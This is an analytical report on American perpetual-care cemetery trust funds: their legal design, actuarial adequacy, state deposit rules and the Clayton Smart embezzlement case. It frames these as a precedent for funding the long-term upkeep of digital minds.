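# Perpetual-care cemetery funds: underfunding, theft and abandonment, and what they predict for funds to keep digital minds running

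## What a perpetual-care fund is and how it is meant to work

A perpetual-care fund is a trust meant to pay for a cemetery's upkeep forever. Each time the cemetery sells a grave, it gives part of the price to a trustee, who invests the money, and the earnings pay for mowing and repairs. According to a 2001 article by the actuary Hayden Burrus in the trade magazine International Cemetery & Funeral Management, some cemeteries set up these funds voluntarily, and nearly every American state later required them, with exceptions. California calls them endowment care funds.

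A cemetery needs a perpetual-care fund because its graves still need maintenance after it has sold its last plot. Until then, plot sales pay for the groundskeepers, the roads and the office, but each sale leaves one fewer plot to sell and adds a grave to look after. The California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau, the state's regulator, describes a gradual decline in which falling sales leave less money for maintenance and security as a cemetery fills, and the reduced spending on security raises the risk of vandalism. The Bureau likens the fund to a retirement account for the cemetery.

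Unlike a person saving for retirement, who normally leaves the account alone while still earning wages, most Californian cemeteries spend all of their fund's income every year, however many plots they have left to sell, and state law lets them. Current sales cover any upkeep the fund's income does not. Zinner, in *Funded Cemetery Maintenance Funds*, complains that spending the income this way suits owners who want cash now and have little reason to build up the fund. It also means that for decades nobody has to find out whether the fund alone could pay for the cemetery's upkeep.

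### From the sale to the mowing

Plot buyers usually pay a care fee of 5% to 15% of the plot price, on top of that price, according to the Funeral Consumers Alliance (2023), a consumer group. A few cemeteries bill the family every year instead. The rules for handling this money vary by state. The Michigan Legislature's *Cemetery Regulation Act* (1968), since amended many times, is a fairly complete example. Since January 2009, a cemetery starting a fund has had to deposit $50,000 before it sells anything. Every month after that, it must add at least 15% of the previous month's receipts from selling burial rights, which let the buyer use a plot for burial while the cemetery keeps the land.

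The money goes to a trustee, which in Michigan must be a bank or another regulated financial institution with the power to run trusts. The trust is irrevocable, so the cemetery cannot take the deposits back. The trustee is meant to keep the owner from controlling the money directly, and states differ in how independent the trustee must be. The Arizona Legislature's *32-2194.27. Restrictive use of income from endowed-care fund; obligation* rules out any trustee in which an officer, director or owner of the cemetery has a financial interest. Michigan is less strict. It lets a cemetery replace its trustee if the regulator consents, and even direct the investments itself if it insures the full amount against its own misconduct or mistakes as a fiduciary. Some states also protect the fund from outsiders. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 8:454.1* bars the cemetery's creditors from seizing the fund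 or its income.

The deposits form the principal of the trust, and the cemetery may spend only the income it earns. This rule is central to the fund's design, because leaving the principal untouched is meant to let it support the graves indefinitely. In Michigan, only a court can release the principal, and only if the regulator asks.

How much a trustee can pay out then depends heavily on what counts as income. Interest and dividends count, but gains from selling shares for more than the trust paid mostly do not. Maryland's statute, as Counsel Stack prints it, requires all such gains to be added to principal, and California requires trustees to add back at least half. Burrus thought the distinction arbitrary and harmful, since a dollar of growth adds as much to a fund as a dollar of interest. Arizona and some other states now also permit a trustee to pay out a percentage of the fund's value.

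Last, the trustee pays the income to the cemetery, which does the maintenance. Michigan forbids the cemetery to spend this income on salaries for its owners or officers, and requires a yearly report on the fund with accountant-certified figures. The trustee protects the principal but has no duty to check that the cemetery spends the income on care. For that, the public depends on the cemetery's own records and whoever audits them.

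### What the cemetery owes, and to whom

"Perpetual care" covers less than the name suggests. Michigan defines it as the work needed to keep the property presentable, including cutting the grass "at reasonable intervals", reseeding graves, pruning trees so that visitors can reach the plots, and repairing buildings and drives. Maryland does not let a cemetery spend the fund on memorials or monuments, so the fund cannot pay to repair a toppled headstone. Older agreements are often vaguer. The Maine Municipal Association's *Cemetery Trust Funds* warns town officials that many perpetual-care documents name no particular services, and advises them to provide ordinary upkeep in those cases.

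New York has a more telling limit. Its statute, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2026, obliges a cemetery corporation to offer buyers an agreement to care for their plot perpetually, but only so far as the income from their payment "will permit". A cemetery that spends all the income of an inadequate fund and then lets the plot go has arguably kept that agreement. (The corporation has a separate duty to maintain the cemetery as a whole, with its own fund.)

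California's code describes endowment care as fulfilling a duty that the people who pay owe to "the persons interred and to be interred", and as protecting the public from derelict burial grounds. Trust law normally requires a beneficiary who can hold the trustee to account, but neither the dead nor the public at large can easily go to court. New York addresses this by treating the care of graves as a charitable purpose and having the state attorney general enforce it.

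In *Lucker v Bayside Cemetery*, a case about a run-down cemetery in Queens, the appeal court ruled that relatives of the dead had no standing to sue over the perpetual-care trust (Freeman, 2013, *Relatives of Persons Buried in Defendant Cemetery Could Not Sue As Beneficiaries*). One plaintiff did have standing, because he had paid into the trust himself. The court reasonably feared that suits over every lot and grave would drain the trust they were supposed to protect. But the people who paid will die, usually long before the obligation ends, and enforcement then rests with a public official who has plenty of other work. Michigan likewise gives its attorney general power over these funds, even where the beneficiaries are indefinite.

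### Cemeteries that the rules leave out

Many American graves are in cemeteries that the law does not require to keep a perpetual-care fund. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed state regulators for its 2011 report *Death Services*. Of the 36 who answered a question about exemptions, 29 said their state exempted some cemeteries from regulation, such as religious, municipal and family burial grounds. Eighteen of 37 kept no data on how many cemeteries their state had, so the share of graves in exempt cemeteries is hard to estimate.

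Michigan exempts any cemetery that a municipality, a church or a religious institution owns and operates. It also waives the trust requirement for burial grounds of ten acres or less that belong to an existing nonprofit body and had a burial before 15 September 1968, the day the act took effect. California, whose regulator licenses only private, nonreligious cemeteries, requires funds only for those founded on or after 7 September 1955. When the Bureau studied the matter in 2017, 142 of its 195 licensed cemeteries were older than that. All but four of the 142 had set up a fund anyway, which made them subject to the same rules as the rest.

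The religious and municipal exemptions seem to rest on the presumption that a town can pay for upkeep through taxes and a congregation through donations. That presumption does not always hold, as in the case of Bayside Cemetery, which belongs to a religious corporation, Congregation Shaare Zedek, as Justice Saxe noted at the start of the *Lucker* opinion. New York does require religious corporations to keep in trust any perpetual-care money they accept. Federal law adds little. The Funeral Rule, which requires funeral homes to disclose their prices, does not cover a cemetery without a funeral home on site, according to the Federal Trade Commission's guide *Shopping for Funeral Services*.

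### Preneed money is a different trust

Cemeteries and funeral homes also sell funerals, markers, burial vaults (the outer containers that hold coffins) and other goods and services in advance. Most states require the seller to put some of the payment in a preneed trust until the customer dies; 33 of the 38 regulators who answered GAO's question about this reported such a rule. People easily confuse preneed trusts with perpetual-care funds because the same company may hold both and thieves have often stolen from both together.

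A preneed trust has quite different obligations from a perpetual-care fund. It holds money for a particular purchase by a particular person, and it pays out everything, including principal, once the seller delivers. Under Michigan's rules for sales made before 2005, for example, a cemetery had to hold at least $100 for each vault or 130% of what the vaults would cost it, whichever was more. A buyer who asked in writing could get the deposit back within 30 days, and the cemetery withdrew the money when it installed the vault. If the money is missing when a funeral takes place, a family with a contract finds out that week. A perpetual-care fund never has to deliver a particular item on a particular day, so the first visible sign of a shortfall may be uncut grass.

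### How big the deposit has to be

Suppose a grave costs $10 a year to keep, the fund earns 5% a year, and costs never rise. The deposit must then be large enough for 5% of it to come to $10:

$10 / 0.05 = $200

The trustee pays out the full $10 each year, the $200 stays where it is, and the arrangement can run indefinitely.

Wages and fuel go up, though. Call the first year's cost *c*, the return *r* and the yearly rise in costs *g*, with the first bill falling due a year after the deposit. The sum needed today is the value of all the future bills, each one discounted by the return the money will earn while it waits:

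c/(1 + r) + c(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + c(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as returns outpace costs the terms shrink, and the endless series adds up to a finite amount, c/(r − g). If the $10 cost rises 2% a year, the deposit has to be

$10 / (0.05 − 0.02) = $333

The extra $133 pays for growth. In its first year the $333 fund earns $16.67, pays the $10 bill and keeps $6.67, so it grows 2% to $340. The next bill also rises 2%, to $10.20, and the fund can keep pace from then on only if it keeps reinvesting two-fifths of what it earns.

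The $200 fund holds back none of its income. It still earns $10 a year while the annual bill rises to $12.19 after ten years, about $20 after 35, and $72 after a century, when the fund's income would cover roughly a seventh of it. If the trustee could spend principal to pay every bill in full, the money would run out in the 32nd year. Because the principal is locked, the care instead declines gradually over decades, and no one could name a particular year in which the fund failed.

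In its 2017 study, California's regulator, the Cemetery and Funeral Bureau, divided a yearly cost of $11.34 per burial space by 4.66%, the yield of the state's funds, to get $243. This calculation accounts for rising costs only because the Bureau also assumed that the funds would grow at least as fast as inflation after paying out the 4.66%, so the yield represents *r* − *g*. With 2% inflation, the investments would need a total return of about 6.7%. The Bureau also calculated that if a $1 million fund paid out $46,600 a year and did not grow, ten years of 2% inflation would reduce the value of the yearly payout to the equivalent of $38,228.

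The required deposit is very sensitive to the gap between the rate of return and the rate at which costs rise. If returns drop from 5% to 4%, the $333 becomes $500. If returns stay at 5% and costs rise by 4% a year, it becomes $1,000, and if costs rise by 5% or more, no deposit is enough. Costs are also less steady than the formula implies. Burrus pointed out that a fund must cover occasional large jobs, such as repaving roads or replacing roofs, as well as accidents such as floods and fires unless the cemetery has insurance. At the 5% inflation he assumed, a restoration that cost $50,000 in 2000 would cost $133,000 in 2020 and about $6.6 million in 2100.

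Few legislatures seem to have done this calculation. They mostly set the deposit as a share of the selling price, which need not reflect the cost of maintaining the grave. Burrus attributed the details to "political compromise and legislative fiat" rather than to actuarial reasoning.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers, such as an emulated human brain or an AI system that turned out to be conscious. It would need electricity, hardware and someone to look after both for as long as it ran. Anyone who wanted to guarantee that in advance would be in much the same position as a person buying a grave, because they would be paying once, or early, towards a cost with no end date, for a beneficiary who may be unable to complain if the money runs short. Nobody has a long record of doing this for digital minds, but American cemeteries have been doing it for their dead, under state deposit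 rules, since at least the 1930s.

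## How much the law made cemeteries set aside, from the 1930s to today

### Care by private arrangement

Many American cemeteries of the 19th century sold lots without setting aside money for upkeep. According to *Cemetery Accounts* (Mucklow, 1935), a handbook for accountants, the older cemeteries would usually agree to look after a lot forever if its owner asked and paid a fixed sum. Mount Auburn Cemetery, near Boston, put such payments into a shared Repair Fund, according to its 1896 report. In its books, it credited each lot with the sum its owner had paid and, every year, with a proportionate share of the fund's income. An old account-book page on the transcription website FromThePage records a payment of this kind from a dead woman's estate to keep Lot No. 833 in repair.

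Optional care covered only the lots whose owners paid for it and provided nothing for the upkeep of the cemetery as a whole. Mucklow noted that when an old cemetery later wanted to bring all its ground under care, it often could not find the owners of lots sold long before. The cost then fell on owners who were willing to contribute and on the lots still for sale.

*Cemeteries in the City Plan*, a 1950 report by the American Planning Association, says that leaving the care of graves to lot owners "always results in neglect", and that paying for care out of sales profits or taxes had not worked either. Planners inspecting a neglected cemetery could expect to find sunken graves, abandoned lots and missing burial records. The report gives no figures for how common these problems were, so it is best read as the judgement of people who had to deal with the bad cases.

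The first deposit laws were a response to speculation as well as neglect. In the late 1920s and early 1930s, promoters sold burial lots as investments. A buyer would pay $100 for a lot, the cemetery's salesman would resell it for $150, and the next buyer would hope for $200. The planners reported that promoters dedicated more than 600 cemeteries this way and that investors put an estimated $20 million into such deals in Southern California alone. Mucklow, writing just after the boom, found that many cemeteries could not pay their trusts what they owed and that states were responding with new laws. Minnesota required new cemeteries to deposit 20% of their gross proceeds from lot sales. Pennsylvania required 10% in 1933. A Texas law of 1934 required 20 cents per square foot until the fund reached $100,000, and at least 10 cents after that.

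### California's fixed sum

California passed its General Cemetery Act in 1931, according to the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions' *Background Paper for the Cemetery and Funeral Bureau* (2024). In 1935, according to Mucklow, state law still set no minimum deposit, though it let the real-estate commission stop lot sales that amounted to misrepresentation or fraud. Instead, the trade association set the minimum deposit for cemeteries that advertised perpetual care at 25 cents per square foot of grave, $15 for a crypt and $5 for a niche.

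Four years later the legislature put the same three figures into the statute. At 25 cents a square foot, the deposit for a grave of 26 square feet, the size the California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau uses in its history of the deposits, was $6.50. The state's first legal minimum therefore appears to have come from the industry, which had chosen it as a condition for using a phrase in advertisements.

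Mucklow's cost figures show roughly how much care 25 cents per square foot could pay for. His standard lot covered 200 square feet and held six graves, so it contributed $50, which would earn $1.50 a year at his assumed return of 3%. Using the accounts of one well-kept cemetery, and allowing for wear on its roads and buildings, he put the full care of such a lot at $6.66 a year. Plainer care, which meant maintaining the roads and fences and keeping the weeds down, might cost a quarter of that, or about $1.67. Even before any rise in wages, the income nearly covered plainer care but paid for less than a quarter of full care.

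At first the minimum deposit applied only to cemeteries that chose to have a fund. The 1955 law made funds compulsory but did not cover existing cemeteries, and 68 of the cemeteries the Bureau licensed in 2017 dated from before 1900. Nearly all the older cemeteries opted in, but they had to make the minimum deposit only on graves they sold from then on. The Bureau says this late start partly explains the shortfalls it found.

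Laws commonly exempted existing cemeteries. Missouri's 1961 law did, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Maintenance, upkeep growing issues for cemeteries near and far*. Burrus, in International Cemetery & Funeral Management, called it inherently unfair for earlier buyers to contribute nothing, because later buyers must then fund the care of the whole cemetery, a burden that is heaviest where few plots remain. Texas addresses this problem when a cemetery converts to perpetual care. Under the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Chapter 712. Perpetual Care Cemeteries*, the company must start the fund with the amount it would have paid in since its first sale, or with the statutory opening deposit if that is larger. This requirement presumably discourages some owners from converting.

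California's other problem was that it set its minimum as a fixed dollar amount, which lost value to inflation every year until the legislature passed a new one. The table converts each minimum from the year of its act to 2017 dollars, using the federal consumer price index.

| Year of act | Minimum per grave | Value when set (2017 dollars) | Value when next changed (2017 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
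| 1939 | $6.50 | $115 | $61 |
| 1951 | $13.00 | $123 | $113 |
| 1957 | $16.90 | $147 | $139 |
| 1961 | $22.10 | $181 | $148 |
| 1969 | $26.00 | $174 | $112 |
| 1976 | $32.50 | $140 | $97 |
| 1980 | $39.00 | $116 | $87 |
| 1986 | $45.50 | $102 | $79 |
| 1992 | $58.50 | $102 | $67 |
| 2008 (in force January 2009) | $117.00 | $133 | still in force in 2017, at $117 |

After nine increases in 78 years, the minimum deposit was worth $2 more than at the start, adjusted for inflation. Its value peaked around 1961. From then until 1986, each new minimum was worth less than the one before, because the legislature raised it by less than the inflation since the previous increase.

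The required deposit lost the most value to inflation during the two longest freezes. Prices nearly doubled between 1939 and 1951 while the deposit stayed at $6.50. The legislature then doubled it to $13, or 50 cents per square foot, which only matched the national average charge the planners had reported a year earlier. During the second freeze, from 1992 to 2008, inflation cut the deposit's value by about a third. The deposit doubled again in 2009, but adjusted for inflation it was still worth slightly less than in 1976.

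Adjusting for consumer prices somewhat understates the loss, because most of the cost of a cemetery is labour, and American wages rose a good deal faster than prices over these decades. Mucklow expected this in 1935, and doubted that machinery beyond what cemeteries already used could save much. He probably underestimated the savings from machinery, so adjusting for wages alone would overstate the loss.

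A freeze also does permanent harm, because the fund receives only one deposit per grave. For a grave sold in 2007, the cemetery had to deposit at least $58.50, and unless it chose to pay more, that is all the fund will ever receive for that grave. The 2009 increase and those that followed the Bureau's study applied to later sales. An old deposit's value depends on how the trustee invests it. The $6.50 from 1939 would have grown to $115 by 2017 if it had kept up with prices. If it had stayed in bonds, with all the interest paid out, it would still be $6.50, earning about 30 cents a year at the 4.66% that Californian funds averaged.

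### A share of the price or a sum per square foot

Most states avoid the need for new votes by requiring a share of the selling price. When the Bureau collected other states' rules in August 2017, New Mexico had the highest share for graves, at 25% of the price after discounts. Minnesota and Tennessee required 20%, and most of the rest required 10% or 15%. Six states set a fixed sum per square foot: Nevada ($5), California ($4.50), Arizona ($2.75), Utah ($1.50), Hawaii ($1) and Nebraska. Nebraska required 50 cents in cemeteries with upright monuments and 25 cents in park-style ones, so a park-style grave there brought in $6.50, the same amount California had required in 1939. Delaware had no deposit law.

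Burrus preferred to set the deposit as a percentage of the grave's price. If prices rise with the cost of care, the deposit rises too, without a change in the law. He also thought it fair that people who buy expensive plots should contribute more. Mucklow had argued in 1935 that the charge should instead depend on area, because a square foot of grass costs the same to mow whatever its owner paid, and the planners agreed with him in 1950. Mucklow suspected that many cemeteries used percentages because salesmen found them easier to sell. He knew of two cemeteries on opposite sides of one city, within ten miles of each other, where the average lot sold for $1,000 at one and $400 at the other. A 25% deposit at the first would be $250 and a 10% deposit at the second would be $40, for lots that might need identical care.

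Mucklow was right about what a grave needs, and a charge by area would work well if someone updated it every year. But Burrus was right about what legislatures do, and California shows what can happen when one is responsible for the updates.

Some states try to get both advantages by adding a floor to the percentage. Georgia required 15% of the net price in 2017, with a minimum of $65 that moved with the consumer price index. Texas requires 15% of the price or $1.75 per square foot, whichever is more. These floors are so low that they rarely matter. Georgia's applied only to graves that sold for less than about $433. The Texas floor is $45.50 for a 26-square-foot grave, so it applies only if the grave sells for less than about $303. It is less than half of the state's original 20 cents per square foot, adjusted for inflation.

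Here is what four states would have collected under the 2017 rules on a 26-square-foot grave priced at $2,000 or $600, assuming no discounts.

| State | Rule | Deposit at $2,000 | Deposit at $600 | Yearly income on the $2,000 grave's deposit, at 4.66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 25% of price | $500 | $150 | $23.30 |
| Texas | 15%, or $1.75 per sq ft if more | $300 | $90 | $13.98 |
| California | $4.50 per sq ft | $117 | $117 | $5.45 |
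| Nebraska (park-style) | 25 cents per sq ft | $6.50 | $6.50 | $0.30 |

If care costs $11.34 a year, the Bureau's figure for a Californian grave, New Mexico's deposit on the more expensive grave would pay for it twice over, and Nebraska's would pay for about ten days of it. Mowing in Nebraska is probably cheaper than watering a lawn in California, but hardly by enough to close that gap. California's rule protects the $600 grave better than Texas's does. A deposit set as a percentage of the price gives poor protection in cheap cemeteries, which seem the least likely to have other money once their plots are sold.

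The size of the deposit also depends on which price the percentage applies to. The Annotated Code of Maryland's *Business Regulation Article, Title 5* (2018) requires 10% of the "actual selling price", so a cemetery that halves its price in a promotion also halves its deposit. The Louisiana Cemetery Board's *Chapter 15. Cemetery Care Fund* (2025) prevents this by requiring at least 10% of the undiscounted price of a comparable space in the same cemetery.

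The fund also earns less when the cemetery delays its deposit. Mucklow advised cemeteries that sold on instalments to take the deposit out of the last payments, partly because an early deposit left them less cash to spend and partly because a trustee might refuse to return the money if the buyer cancelled. Texas and Maryland still let the seller wait until the buyer has paid in full. On a three-year plan, the fund loses up to three years of earnings on the deposit.

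### New York's two funds

New York requires separate funds for current and future upkeep. Under its statute, as FindLaw prints it, a cemetery corporation must put at least 10% of the gross proceeds of each sale into a permanent maintenance fund and another 15% into a current maintenance fund. The sale of a $2,000 grave therefore adds at least $200 to the permanent fund and $300 to the current one. The corporation must also collect $35 for the permanent fund at every burial. The current fund pays for ordinary care, and the cemetery may spend all of it. Cemeteries normally can't spend the principal of the permanent fund, though the state now lets some pay out a percentage of its value.

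The burial charge is useful because it keeps bringing in money after the cemetery has sold its last plot, when the percentage deposits have stopped. Families often buy a lot decades before they fill it, and the planners of 1950 estimated that the last burial might come 50 or 100 years after the sale. Like California's deposit, the $35 charge has the weakness of being a fixed sum.

When a cemetery has sold all its burial rights, whatever remains in the current fund, which could be a large sum or nothing, moves into the permanent one, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The two deposits total 25%, the same as New Mexico's, but a New York cemetery can spend three-fifths of the money immediately, and probably will if it is short of cash.

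The statute also lets a court raise or lower either percentage for a particular cemetery, if the cemetery or the state cemetery board applies. The court can also release principal from the permanent fund. The cemetery must treat that money as a loan unless it can clearly show that its future revenue will not cover repayment. Releasing principal can help a cemetery in trouble, but such a cemetery is also less likely to repay the fund.

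Care of individual lots is a separate, optional purchase in New York, and the cemetery promises this care only so far as the income "will permit". By 15 March each year, the officers must divide the past year's income from these payments among the lots, charge each lot for its care, and carry any surplus forward to cover a bad year. Mount Auburn kept its accounts in much the same way in 1896.

Mucklow recommended this kind of promise. He wrote that nobody could predict the interest rate or the price of labour a century ahead, and so asked whether a cemetery should promise any specific work at all. He suggested it might be wiser to promise only to deposit a stated sum, invest it safely and spend all the income on care. This avoids guaranteeing work that the income may not cover, but it moves the whole risk from the cemetery to the lot, which gets less care if wages rise faster than the income.

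### Whether the deposits were ever enough

One of cemetery owners' two main arguments for keeping deposits low is that higher deposits would raise prices for buyers. Capital News Service's *Proposed cemetery regulations prompt heated debate* (1997) reported that Maryland operators told legislators that higher trust requirements would cut their revenue and force them to raise prices. That bill seems to have concerned preneed money, but the same argument applies to perpetual care. Mucklow conceded in 1935 that setting aside nearly 30% of the price might be "prohibitive" for a cemetery run for profit. Raising a 10% deposit to 25% would add $300 to the price of a $2,000 grave if the cemetery passed on the whole increase.

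The other argument is that licensed cemeteries compete with cemeteries that don't have to deposit anything. John Llewellyn of Forest Lawn, a large cemetery company in Los Angeles, cited an estimate that California had more than 1,000 active cemeteries, of which the state licensed only about 200. A licensed cemetery that charges for future care may well lose buyers to a church or municipal cemetery that doesn't. Extending the rules to all cemeteries is politically hard. When one of the 1997 Maryland bills proposed to regulate religious cemeteries, the head of the state's Catholic conference called it a "breach of religious law".

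Both arguments have some truth, but about 60% of California's endowment care cemeteries reported depositing more than the legal minimum in 2016, so competition evidently did not keep most of them at the minimum. The remaining 40% may be the ones with the cheapest rivals.

Zinner, who wrote as executive director of the Jewish funeral organisation Kavod v'Nichum, thinks the minimums mislead buyers. He argues that requiring a deposit gives the impression that someone has worked out how much is enough, but the percentages are typically arbitrary, and the state neither tests whether a fund is adequate nor has the power to make it so. He wants each cemetery to carry out an actuarial analysis rather than follow a better percentage. The analysis would cover upkeep, capital repairs, inflation, future sales and investment returns, and the cemetery would make catch-up payments if it projected a shortage.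 Zinner (2021), in *Testimony on SB 192*, told Maryland's senate that a perpetual-care fund has to last "for 100 years and more" and that judging it takes an actuary rather than an investment manager.

In *Responses to "Fully Funded Cemetery Maintenance Funds"*, Zinner published replies from people in the trade. Burrus agreed with him and said that, in one detailed study, he had found setting aside 25% to 30% adequate for that client. One client is weak evidence for a national rule, and Burrus said the right share depends on things like how early a cemetery began saving. Still, 25% to 30% is two or three times what many states require.

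Doug Kinzer, a cemetery manager in Florida, made a quick estimate of mowing costs and was surprised by the result. Contractors there charged about $45 to mow an acre once, so mowing 50 acres 39 times a year would cost $87,750. A fund earning 4% would need about $2.19 million to pay for that, before it spent anything on roads, mausoleums or records. Kinzer thought the total supported Zinner's view, but it looks less alarming when divided among the graves. At Mucklow's 900 graves per acre, mowing costs $1.95 per grave each year, which a deposit of about $49, roughly a tenth of the price of a $500 grave, would cover at 4%.

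This holds only if the contractors never raise their prices. If mowing costs rise 3% a year and the fund earns a total of 4%, the deposit must be $1.95 / (0.04 − 0.03), or $195. Whether a 10% deposit is adequate also depends on how many graves fit on an acre and what they sell for. At the Bureau's $243 per grave, a 10% deposit is enough if graves sell for at least about $2,430, a 15% deposit if they sell for at least $1,620, and a 25% deposit if they sell for at least $972. These figures support Zinner's complaint that the percentages are arbitrary more strongly than they support any claim that the percentages are always too low.

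Maryland's figures allow a rough check of a 10% rule across a whole state. *Written Testimony by David Zinner on House Bill 243* reports that 85 registered cemeteries held about $90 million in perpetual-care money in the 2018 fiscal year. That averages a little over $1 million each, which at 4% would produce about $42,000 a year, less than half of Kinzer's mowing bill for 50 acres. The comparison suggests a problem but doesn't prove one, because many Maryland cemeteries may be smaller than 50 acres and those still selling plots have time to add to their funds.

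Cemeteries sometimes charge far more for care than the legal minimum. Hillside Cemetery's *Prices Effective September 1, 2024* (2024) lists $2,400 for perpetual care of one grassed grave in its society sections, or $350 a year for seasonal care. These are retail prices for an optional service, and the yearly one must include a large margin, since $2,400 would have to earn nearly 15% a year to produce $350. Both prices are probably higher than the actual cost of care, but the one-time charge is about 20 times what California required in 2017.

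Llewellyn was the most substantial critic among those who replied to Zinner. He accepted that many cemeteries, perhaps most, were not on track to pay for their own upkeep once they had nearly sold out, and he blamed their boards. But he rejected a uniform rule and preferred to let each board decide. He argued that no single figure could suit every cemetery, because Forest Lawn waters its grass all year and looks after a large collection of statues, while cemeteries elsewhere rely on rain and mow less often. Forest Lawn's own board projected the fund's size, income and costs every year. It aimed to have the fund cover all maintenance by the time the cemetery was 80% sold, which would leave time to correct a mistake.

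But this is close to the analysis that Zinner wants every cemetery to do. The two men disagree mainly about whether anyone should force boards to do it, and Llewellyn's low opinion of most boards makes a voluntary system hard to defend. Llewellyn had better grounds for doubting that regulators would do the job well. He recalled that the last time California's cemetery industry proposed a higher deposit, the state's Department of Consumer Affairs opposed the bill. After speaking at a meeting of cemetery regulators, Burrus thought that they considered adequacy important but "aren't daring enough to be the first state" with a tough law.

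## How the funds were stolen, and why regulators noticed late: the 1990s to 2026

In 1995, fraud, thefts from care funds and the resale of graves came to light at California cemeteries. The state then had one licensing board for cemeteries and another for funeral directors and embalmers. Both were failing, and the legislature let them lapse. The Cemetery and Funeral Bureau now does their work.

The theft of a perpetual-care fund leaves very little evidence while plot sales still pay for the mowing, whereas a family can find evidence that a grave has been resold. The owner, trustee, accountants and regulator are best placed to notice the theft because they see the accounts. In the largest known case, which began in Michigan in 2004, the owner stole the money and the regulator did not follow up a written warning.

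### How Clayton Smart paid for 28 cemeteries

The Loewen Group, a Canadian company that was then North America's second-largest cemetery and funeral business, bought 28 Michigan cemeteries in the 1990s before it went bankrupt. According to *The Grave Robbers*, an article in the Detroit business magazine *DBusiness*, Craig Bush, a lawyer who had worked for Loewen, became their owner in 2001. Customers complained about hard selling, refused refunds, and crypts that the cemeteries had sold but never built. State auditors began examining the books in 2003, and Bush announced that he would sell the cemeteries.

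The buyer was Clayton Smart, an oil and gas speculator from Okmulgee, Oklahoma, who had once filed for bankruptcy. He had no experience running cemeteries and lacked the money to buy them. William Leyton, a convicted forger who testified under a deal with prosecutors, said Smart was a front for Leyton and a partner. They liked the cemeteries' good cash flow and the more than $60 million in trust.

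Smart applied for the state's approval in October 2003. Deutsche Bank considered financing the purchase but, by Leyton's account, dropped it when background checks turned up negative information on everyone involved. In February 2004 Smart's side sent Bush a photocopied $100 million Treasury certificate as proof that it could pay. The amount was misspelled, and the Treasury issues no such certificate. Bush's lawyer told DBusiness that she had raised the forgery at a meeting with Smart and the state's cemetery commissioner, who barely reacted. She had the impression that the state wanted Bush out and saw Smart as a rescuer.

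Smart's application also named a general manager whom Tennessee had banned from the funeral business years earlier, amid allegations that he had stolen from a cemetery that went bankrupt. The commissioner approved the change of control on 17 August 2004, and Bush and Smart signed two days later. DBusiness reports the price as $31 million, plus more than $6.5 million in debts owed to Bush that Smart agreed to pay off.

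*Stealing from the dead*, Parloff's August 2007 article in Fortune, describes what state investigators believed happened next. As soon as the sale closed, Smart had the trust money moved from a Michigan bank to a Smith Barney brokerage office, where a broker named Mark Singer handled it. About $12 million went from there to Bush's account in September, and another $10 million followed over the next few months. This $22 million was about 70% of the $31 million price, so the cemeteries' own trust money appears to have paid for most of the purchase.

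Court records cited by DBusiness show that six days after the sale, Bush told the bank to wire $2,442,427 from three cemetery trusts to a corporation he controlled. On 31 August, Smart asked for another $12 million to be sent to his personal account at Smith Barney. That day, $6,586,637 went to Bush from an account in the names of Smart and his wife. Prosecutors argued that Bush would not have pressed the bank to release the money unless he knew it was paying for his own interest in the cemeteries. They had not criminally charged him by 2008, when he agreed to return most of the $22 million that a judge had frozen.

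Much of the rest went into investments that were hard to value. A state auditor concluded that $31 million, about 45% of the trust money, had gone to Quest Minerals and Exploration, an Oklahoma company whose oil and gas leases had a market value of $106,000. (DBusiness reported the sum as $20 million, recorded as a loan.) On paper, Quest's president was a 78-year-old woman who lived in a run-down mobile home. She was the aunt of Smart's wife, and she told the authorities that Smart had her sign the paperwork. Most of the money soon left Quest, and some of it went to Bush, so these sums overlap with the $22 million.

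Another 54% of the trust money went into hedge funds and similar private investments. About $7 million of that was in a legitimate Cayman Islands fund. About $25 million went to a Nevada firm connected to Carter Green, the man behind the forged Treasury certificate. In 2007 a Michigan court convicted Green of helping Smart.

Midwest Memorial Group, a later owner of the cemeteries, accused the hedge fund administrator International Fund Services of Ireland of helping to hide the thefts. Courthouse News Service's *'A Modern-Day Case of Grave Robbery'* reports Midwest's allegation that the administrator backdated transactions by up to three months so that Smart would appear to have assets when Smith Barney was deciding on a loan. Midwest also alleged that Smart and Singer sent false monthly statements to the cemeteries, their auditors and the state. These claims come from one side of a lawsuit,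 but if they are right, anyone who checked the trusts by reading the statements would have found nothing wrong.

Smart also failed to make the deposits due on new sales. The Michigan Governor's Office alleged in *Granholm Calls for Extradition of Man Charged with Embezzling $70 Million* (2007) that he took up to $61 million from the trusts and never paid in up to $9 million. Parloff reports that the combined $70 million was about 31% of all cemetery trust money in Michigan, which implies that the state's trusts held roughly $226 million.

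None of these figures separates perpetual-care money from preneed money. The cemeteries held both, and Midwest alleged that Bush and Singer had already mixed the two in hedge funds in 2003, though the law forbade pooling them. It is therefore unclear how much of the $70 million was meant for mowing and repairs.

### Forest Hill and the people who noticed

In December 2004 Smart bought Forest Hill, a group of cemeteries and funeral homes in Memphis, Tennessee. One of the Michigan charges was that he used $4.3 million from the Michigan cemeteries to buy it. Forest Hill had about $29 million in trust, of which around $22 million was preneed money in insurance policies. Each policy guaranteed enough to pay for a customer's funeral whenever the customer died.

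Smart quickly cashed in all the policies. An insurer pays much less for a policy surrendered early than at death, so this step alone cost the trusts $9 million. Parloff traces the cash to companies linked to the Michigan cemeteries, a business that made horse trailers, Smart's son, and several accounts Singer controlled. Tennessee prosecutors put the total loss at $20 million.

Customers at Forest Hill could see something was wrong, because they came to collect what they had bought. Geraldine Story's husband died in January 2006, more than 30 years after the couple had prepaid for their funerals. Six hours before the wake, she learned that he would get a painted wooden casket instead of the bronze one in the contract, unless she paid at least $3,995 for a better one. An employee later told her that the money behind her contract and more than 13,000 others had been "skimmed off the top several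 times". She complained to the state board in March.

That July Smart announced that Forest Hill could no longer honour its 13,465 prepaid contracts and that each customer would have to pay another $4,000. He blamed inflation. If everyone had paid, the charge would have raised nearly $54 million, well over twice what prosecutors said was missing.

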